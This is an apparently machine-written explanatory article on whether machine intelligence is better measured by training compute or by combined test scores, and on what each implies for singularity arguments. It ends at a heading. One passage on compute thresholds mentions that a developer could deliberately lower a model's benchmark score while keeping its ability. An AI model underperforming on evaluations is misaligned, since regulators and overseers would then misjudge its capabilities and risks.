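# Measuring machine intelligence by computing power or by test scores, and what each says about progress toward superintelligence

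## What has to be measured, and the terms the debate uses

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI), once it can improve itself, will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds humans. This assumes that intelligence is a quantity, but there is no agreed way to measure it in machines, so people who argue about AI progress mostly use one of two substitutes. One is computing power, the number of arithmetic steps used to build or run a system. The other is test scores, combined in roughly the way psychologists calculate an IQ. The two can show different amounts of progress over the same years, and much of the disagreement about how near superintelligence is arises from people using different measures.

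### The hypothesis and its parts

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quoted this prediction in *Technological Singularity*, the 1993 essay that brought the word "singularity" into wide use.

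The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will come soon after that. Good's reasoning supports the last step: each generation of machines builds a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed amount, and enough of these steps add up to AI++. This works only if gains in intelligence keep bringing proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the most crucial assumption. He also concedes that "AI+" and "AI++" have meaning only if intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, but for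 most of the argument he assumes a measure of it.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, drops the word "singularity", which had picked up too many meanings and a techno-utopian aura, and keeps "intelligence explosion". Bostrom's book also contains a small growth model:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is intelligence, $O$ is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and $R$ is how strongly the system resists improvement. $I$ has no unit, although the equation looks like one from physics. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way.

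*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) follows a 2012 volume by Eden and colleagues in dividing any singularity hypothesis into three components: a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that this growth will cause a break in human history. Good, Chalmers and Bostrom take the quantity to be general intelligence.

The growth claim is a strong one. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would still take twenty years, slower than most advocates have in mind. In the hyperbolic model that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value at 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. For the break in history, Thorstad cites Loosemore and Goertzel, who set the minimum at a general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level.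 Thorstad disputes the hypothesis's claims about growth but assumes, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea. That assumption is the subject here, because "doubling" and "a thousand times" are claims about a quantity and are only as clear as that quantity.

### Superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means, in Bostrom's definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat this definition in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. An earlier version, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala date to 1997, used "the best human brains in practically every field" as the standard. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, grades performance within a single domain, from subhuman through par-human to strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin)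 and optimal. A superintelligence is a system that is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition allows for optimal performance because in some domains, such as noughts and crosses, even perfect play cannot beat a competent person.

None of these definitions requires a number. Müller and Bostrom deliberately avoided one when they polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013, because they were unsure whether intelligence can be compared along a single dimension. They asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching that level, and a 75% chance within thirty years.

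The definitions also leave open whether speed counts. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book: a mind like ours but much faster, a large number of smaller minds working together, and a mind that can do things humans cannot do in practice at any speed. Chalmers instead stipulates, for the purposes of his argument, that a faster but otherwise unchanged system is no more intelligent. This matters for measuring intelligence by computing power, because more computing power can make a system faster or run more copies of it without making any one copy better at thinking.

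### How developers build a language model, and where the computing goes

Most of the systems in the current debate are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition.

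In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that follows, then slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that makes that token more likely. It does this over trillions of tokens. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text that it did not train on.

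A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 for making the prediction and 4 for working out the corrections. In networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In this stage the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, many times. A checking program, another model or a human rater scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts,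 because one chain of reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens and may yield only a single score. Training compute is the total FLOP used in pretraining and these later stages.

Inference compute is the work a finished model does to produce an answer, roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, an answer of 10,000 tokens (much of it working that the user may never see) takes about $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, a three-billionth of the pretraining compute. A popular service can produce three billion such answers, which together would take as much compute as pretraining. Users and developers can also use more compute on one hard question by letting the model reason for longer or by running many attempts and keeping the best. So "the computing power behind a model" can mean either the FLOP used to train it or the FLOP used to produce one answer, and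 the model's performance depends on both.

### What an IQ score is

IQ began as a quotient. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, according to the short history in *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*. The Stanford-Binet test of 1916 expressed the result as a percentage, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average fourteen-year-old had an IQ of 140. Test makers later replaced the quotient with a position on a bell curve but kept the name and the average score of 100.

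To construct a modern score, a publisher first gives the test to a large sample of people, the norm group, and records how each age group does. A later test-taker's raw score $X$ then becomes

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{X - M}{SD}$$

where $M$ is the average raw score in the norm group and $SD$ is its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores scatter around the average. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence* used this formula with a 60-question Chinese version of Raven's matrices, a test of visual patterns with a missing piece. On the widely used Wechsler tests, 68% of people fall between 85 and 115, as *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* explains.

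An IQ is therefore a rank within an age group, converted to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person at 70 does better than about 2% of people of the same age, and a person at 140 does better than about 99.6%. This doesn't mean the second person is twice as intelligent, because the ratio between their scores depends on the scale's average and standard deviation, which are conventions. Psychologists also report results on a scale with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, where the same two people score 4 and 18, a ratio of four and a half. With an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they score −2 and 2.67, and the ratio is negative. Haier (2014) similarly notes in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that someone at 130 is in the top 2% of the population, but is not 30% smarter than someone at 100.

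The way IQ is constructed also matters for machines, because IQ would not show an improvement that everybody shared. Haier notes that test publishers have to renew their norm groups from time to time because raw scores have risen over the generations. Each renewal sets the average back to 100.

The other consequence is that the scale has a ceiling. Suppose the norm group for a 60-question test averages 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 8 (figures made up for the example). A perfect paper then earns 137.5, even if the machine that completed it could solve far harder puzzles. Adding harder questions helps only while some people in the norm group can answer them. The norms for the Chinese version of Raven's test came from 5,108 people, and on a bell curve one person in 5,108 scores above about 153. Among all eight billion people alive, one would score above about 195. The formula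 still produces scores beyond that point, but they no longer show a rank among people. In his book, Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455, which would be about 424 standard deviations above the human average. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the book's sixth chapter, such a system might be no more than a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for answering IQ questions.

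### Three kinds of scale

The problem with claims like "twice as intelligent" or "ten times smarter" is that they require what measurement theory calls a ratio scale. An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps, so in Celsius, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. But zero on an interval scale is only a convention, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing being measured. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank in any unit.

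Researchers disagree about which kind of scale IQ is. Haier calls it an interval scale. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (Beaujean, Benson and colleagues, 2018) argues that it is ordinal at best, because a standard deviation describes how much a group of people varies and is not a unit of anything inside one person. The step from 65 to 80 probably covers a different amount of ability than the step from 100 to 115. The ordinal view seems stronger, and Haier's own remark that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136 fits it more easily. On either view IQ is not a ratio scale, and Haier holds that no ratio scale of intelligence exists yet.

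Different parts of the singularity hypothesis need different kinds of scale. Calling a machine superintelligent in Yudkowsky's sense requires ranking it against humans and some idea of what counts as a significant margin. Chalmers's mouse comparison involves two gaps in intelligence, so it needs a scale with steps of known size. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, in which going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 3, from relative growth, in which it counts the same as going from 2 to 4. Absolute growth needs an interval scale and relative growth needs a ratio scale. An ordinal scale can show that machines have improved but not that their improvement is speeding up, because stretching or squeezing parts of the scale would keep the order but change the shape of the curve.

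Chalmers points out that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose successive machines score 100, 110, 120 and so on, gaining 10 each time. The logarithms of those scores are 2.000, 2.041 and 2.079, and the gains shrink with every generation, so no fixed δ holds for the whole series. Chalmers therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence. This is reasonable, but people have few intuitions about how far apart two superhuman machines are.

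Computing power does not have this problem with its scale. Zero FLOP means no computation, every FLOP counts the same, and a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP uses exactly ten times as much computation as one of $10^{24}$ FLOP. But this ratio compares amounts of arithmetic, and it carries over to intelligence only if someone can show how the two are related.

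## The case for computing power as the measure

Supporters of computing power as a measure believe that the history of AI shows this relation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing, money and data going into AI, writes in its overview *AI scaling* that "the story of AI progress is dominated by scale." Supporters claim that compute has been a main cause of the gains and is much easier to measure than the gains themselves, though hardly any of them think that compute is intelligence.

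### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP count can compare systems that have almost nothing else in common. Epoch AI lists a vision network from the University of Montreal, published in May 2010, that took $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate so far, about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which is 2.7 trillion times as much. No test could compare the two this way, because the older network could not attempt the questions that people now give the newer one. Tests also become saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A FLOP count has no maximum and isn't scored against a sample of people, so it works the same way below and above the human level.

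Developers can also work out the figure before training begins. The rule of thumb is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and two thirds of that goes into the corrections, because the software has to trace the error back through the network and also calculate a change for every parameter. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Google trained PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. The rule gives $6 \times (5.4 \times 10^{11}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but it is accurate enough for planning.

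Researchers can also calculate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ in a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of chips, the number of weeks and the share of top speed that the chips reached gives the training compute.

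Counts of training operations are not fully standardized. The database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes fine-tuning, counts integer operations for some older systems, and treats low-precision and high-precision operations as equal. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because later stages usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote. That reason is weaker now that developers use much more computing power for reinforcement learning. These choices matter little in comparisons spanning twelve orders of magnitude, but they could determine whether a model exceeds a legal limit.

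Secrecy is the bigger problem, because developers can easily measure compute but the public often has only estimates. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of the missing ones are the newest leading models, as Our World in Data points out. According to a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had taken less than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

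### Comparing computers with brains

The oldest argument for compute as a measure compares computers with the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is relatively simple. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

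Moravec checked the estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because there was no independent evidence for the fraction Kasparov could apply.

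The forecast also depended on machines' abilities keeping pace with their hardware. The evidence for this was thirty years of computer vision, in which 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex grey patches, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Moravec concluded that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers, and predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would have the power of a brain in the 2020s. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an older estimate of $10^{13}$ operations per second, scaled up from the retina by number of neurons. That estimate had a $10,000 computer reaching this power by about 2020 or 2030.

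Ray Kurzweil extended this reasoning to the singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He put the brain at $10^{16}$ calculations per second, expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020, and dated the singularity to 2045. He predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005. This comparison has a clear meaning only because he was counting calculations.

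The most careful estimate of the brain's computing power is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. It considers four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates what it would take to model the brain's working parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. A typical calculation has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses (connections between neurons), each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, at 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. This gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second.
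- The functional method takes a part of the brain that existing programs can roughly imitate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up. Moravec's estimate is of this kind.
- The limit method uses physics to find an upper bound. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature costs at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second.
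- The communication method reasons from how much information the brain can move around. The report discusses it only briefly.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic range. He concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ is under 10%. These estimates assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create", so they do not mean that a computer of that speed is equivalent to a brain.

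Moravec's hardware forecast was good. According to Carlsmith, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do $10^{14}$ FLOP per second, and within a few years graphics cards for home computers reached that speed, at low precision, for under $2,000. Kurzweil's forecast was too early. At the same 2020 rate, $10^{16}$ FLOP per second cost about a million dollars, a thousand times what he predicted. But fast hardware did not bring human-level AI with it, even though supercomputers passed $10^{14}$ operations per second in the mid-2000s.

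These comparisons mostly left out training. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP to label one picture but took about $10^{19}$ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast from "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might indicate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, one whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. A low anchor was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about $10^{24}$ FLOP ($10^{15}$ FLOP per second for about $10^9$ seconds, or thirty years). The highest, about $10^{41}$ FLOP, was all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. For several anchors in between, Cotra assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and varied how much experience it needed.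 Cotra weighted the anchors, estimated when cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would put each amount within reach, and arrived at a median date of about 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 two years later.

PaLM's training compute passed the lifetime anchor of $10^{24}$ operations in 2022, but the model clearly did not match a thirty-year-old, so a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with that year's methods. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is estimated at about 940 times that anchor. Reaching the evolution anchor would take another twenty years even if training compute kept growing fivefold a year. The anchors are up to seventeen orders of magnitude apart, so the forecast date depends heavily on which one a person believes.

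### Scaling laws

Experiments on language models are better evidence than comparisons with brains. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the pretraining loss falls as a power of the compute $C$, provided that the developer divides the compute well between model size and data:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

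where $C_0$ is a constant fitted to the results. Under this law, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, whatever the starting point. A model with a loss of 3.00 would improve to 2.67 with ten times the compute, to 2.38 with a hundred times and to 2.12 with a thousand times. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before, but the gains shrink from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

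Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022. They added a floor below which the loss cannot fall, because no model can predict every word, and this makes the gains shrink faster as models approach it. They also found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while its Chinchilla had 70 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion. The $6ND$ rule gives nearly the same compute for both, $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for Gopher and $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ for Chinchilla, but Chinchilla was clearly the better model. A scaling law therefore describes what a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute if they balance model size and training text well.

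These results are the strongest part of the case for compute. For most of AI's history, computers got faster while many other things also changed, so it is hard to isolate the effect of compute. In the scaling experiments, researchers varied the compute, kept the method fixed and saw the loss follow a curve. Developers can fit such a curve to small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The link between loss and particular abilities is looser, and a scaling law for one method does not cover algorithmic progress, which gives the same results with less compute.

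A test score also depends partly on how much computing power the tester lets a model use while it works, known as inference compute. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and such tests normally cap the compute an agent may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap changes both an agent's measured capability and how fast the leading models seem to be improving.

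### How fast compute is growing, and why

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is four to six times. The world's supply of computing power has grown more slowly. The table's estimate of that growth comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and its other figures come from *Trends in AI*.

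| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | 3.3× | since 2022 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |

In an analysis of models from 2018 on, Epoch AI traced the growth in training compute to three causes. Each year, the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of a run by 1.53 and the speed of the hardware by 1.41. The product is about 3.6 times a year, a little less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly, because the records for many models are incomplete. Training runs can't keep getting longer at this pace for much more time. At 1.53 times a year, a three-month run would become a two-year run in five years, and the model would be out of date before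 it was finished.

Larger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and better value for money accounts for the rest. Training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance as the year before. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed fivefold growth.

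Training compute has been able to grow faster than the supply of chips because the leading developers started with a small share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. As their share rises, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. Production would have to speed up to sustain the present pace, and Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, and its growth has slowed since then. Epoch AI still expects the main trends to last until 2030. After that, growth in the chip supply seems a safer guide to future training compute than the past growth of training runs.

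The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. One H100 can do about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at low precision, which is Carlsmith's figure for a human brain. By that figure, Colossus 2 would have the raw computing power of about 1.5 million brains, though this comparison doesn't measure how intelligent its software is.

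### Why laws use compute thresholds

Lawmakers turned to compute because they needed to identify potentially dangerous models before anyone could test them. Heim and Koessler argue that no other measure does this as well. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so a law can require precautions, such as protection against theft, during training. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Evasion is difficult because using less compute with the same method produces a weaker model. A developer could, by contrast, deliberately lower a model's benchmark score and keep most of its ability. Compute also tracks cost, so most universities and small companies would stay below the limit. At 2024 rental prices, the chips for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP cost about $7 million and those for $10^{26}$ about $70 million.

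Heim and Koessler also call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, so they recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses one should have to notify the authorities and test the model, and the safeguards required should depend on the test results. European law similarly places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

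The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. In the United States, Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era export rule, used the same threshold, but the Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025. California's SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, still uses the $10^{26}$ figure.

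A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that about 30 public models had been trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP by April 2025, and 2 with more than $10^{26}$. They forecast 103 to 306 models above $10^{25}$ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above $10^{26}$. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date would instead cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year in their median forecast.

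That would be a reason to raise a fixed threshold. Since June 2026, however, Anthropic has recommended a lower one of $10^{25}$ FLOP for large developers, because some highly capable models take less than $10^{26}$, IT之家 reports. In 2024, Heim and Koessler had anticipated both reasons to raise a threshold and reasons to lower it, and thought it unclear which way it should move.

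## The case for test scores combined into a general ability score

People who prefer test scores reply that compute is only an input, and that the finished model's abilities are what matter. Gopher and Chinchilla took nearly the same compute to train, but tests showed that Chinchilla was better. Testing also depends less on what developers publish, since anyone with access to a model can test it even if its training compute is secret.

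One test covers too little, so supporters combine many. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on one set of questions, and that several imperfect tests of mathematics should together estimate that ability better than any one of them. A general ability score also combines tests of different abilities, such as programming, physics and reading. This makes sense only if models that are better at one of these abilities tend to be better at the others. Psychologists studied whether this is true of people more than a century ago.

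### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's performance in classics, French, English, mathematics and music. Children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. The usual measure of this tendency is correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if there is no such tendency, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Spearman's correlations were all positive, and psychologists have since found positive correlations between almost every pair of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that the average correlation between such tests is typically 0.45 to 0.50.

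This did not have to be so. An hour that a child spends on French is an hour less for mathematics, so some of the correlations could well have been negative. Spearman's explanation was that a single general factor, now written $g$, contributes to performance on every test. In its simplest form the theory is

$$z_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

where $z_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, in standard deviations above or below the average, and $g$ is the person's general ability on the same kind of scale. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the connection between the test and $g$. Everything else that affects the score, including luck and skills that only this test requires, goes into $e_i$. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out the same model for AI benchmarks and contrasts it with the assumption behind many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures a separate ability unrelated to the others.

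If the leftover parts $e_i$ of different tests are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through $g$, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should correlate at 0.72. Researchers can't observe the loadings, so they extract the factor by calculating the correlations and working backwards to the loadings.

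Three of the tests that Ilić and Gignac gave to language models are enough to show how. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, GSM8K consists of school-level word problems in arithmetic, and the third test covers statistics, algebra and econometrics. HellaSwag correlated at 0.58 with GSM8K and at 0.61 with the mathematics test, and GSM8K and the mathematics test correlated at 0.80. This gives three equations:

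$$\lambda_H \lambda_G = 0.58 \qquad \lambda_H \lambda_M = 0.61 \qquad \lambda_G \lambda_M = 0.80$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the HellaSwag loading:

$$\lambda_H^2 = \frac{0.58 \times 0.61}{0.80} = 0.44, \qquad \lambda_H = 0.67$$

The same steps give 0.87 for GSM8K and 0.92 for the mathematics test. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance, the spread in its scores, that $g$ accounts for. The shares for the three tests are 44%, 76% and 84%, an average of 68%. Researchers usually report the strength of a general factor as a percentage of this kind.

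The loadings also determine how to score an individual model. The best estimate of $g$ gives the most weight to the tests most closely tied to it, with weights of about 0.12 for HellaSwag, 0.35 for GSM8K and 0.56 for the mathematics test. A model that scores 82%, 40% and 60% on these tests would be 0.47, 1.02 and 0.83 standard deviations above the sample average. The weighted sum is about 0.9, which would be 113 on a scale built like IQ. Like an IQ, this number gives a position relative to a norm group, which here is a set of language models.

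Three correlations are just enough to fix three loadings, so three tests can hardly show that the theory is wrong, but adding a fourth can. Ilić and Gignac also used a set of questions on American history, which correlated at 0.82 with HellaSwag, 0.67 with GSM8K and 0.78 with the mathematics test. Given the loadings above, the history test would need a loading of 0.77 to match its correlation with GSM8K, 0.85 for mathematics and 1.23 for HellaSwag. The last is impossible because a loading cannot exceed 1. Adjusting the other loadings doesn't solve the problem, because no set of four reproduces all six correlations. HellaSwag and the history test share something beyond $g$, possibly the amount of reading involved. With many tests, researchers therefore look for the loadings that best fit all the correlations together, then check whether the remaining errors are large enough to require more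 factors.

### The factor in language models

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Most correlations between tasks were positive, and the average was 0.56, but a single factor fitted the results less well than three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together the three explained 82% of the variance. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, too weak to distinguish from zero with 29 models.

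Burnell and colleagues also found that models given instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. Twenty-nine models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly, although a second statistical method grouped the tasks in much the same way.

Ilić and Gignac had a far larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge were all positively correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73. A single general factor did not fit the data well. The analysis that did fit added a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and made allowances for three pairs of especially similar tests. In that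 analysis, the general factor explained about 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in typical human samples.

The choice of tests probably made the factor look stronger than it is. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and that none involved spatial ability. But they point out that even the purely verbal parts of the Wechsler tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. The AI tests correlate more strongly partly because they are long, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human range.

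*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) is a newer study with harder tests and more recent models. It covers the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmarks included graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming and tasks for AI agents. A standard check supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, to 0.94 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

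The correlation between benchmarks is good news for supporters of a general score, but Haznitrama and colleagues see it as a weakness of current testing because it means that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The combined result correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the result on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle much, but the low correlation suggests that a different choice of tests could produce a weaker general factor.

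On the disagreement between the early studies, *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that the right range of tests for AI may be different.

Epoch AI finds similar agreement among 17 benchmarks in its own collection of results. The median rank correlation between benchmarks, which compares only the order of the models, is 0.73. It is 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, so a model's rank in mathematics is a fairly good guide to its rank in programming.

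Test scores agree partly because the samples include both old and new models. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Reading, arithmetic and general knowledge would also correlate very highly in a human sample that included both small children and adults. Kearns raises a similar problem with model size. In his data, the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for the number of parameters, and a statistical model that treated size separately fitted better and had no such factor. Size can't be the whole explanation, since it correlated at only 0.54 with the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample.

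These objections weaken the idea that language models have one underlying capacity that could be called intelligence, but they weaken the practical argument for a single score less. If larger and newer models are better at nearly everything, whatever the reason, one number can still describe most of the difference between them. That would no longer be true if developers began to specialise, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the general factor has weakened.

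### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

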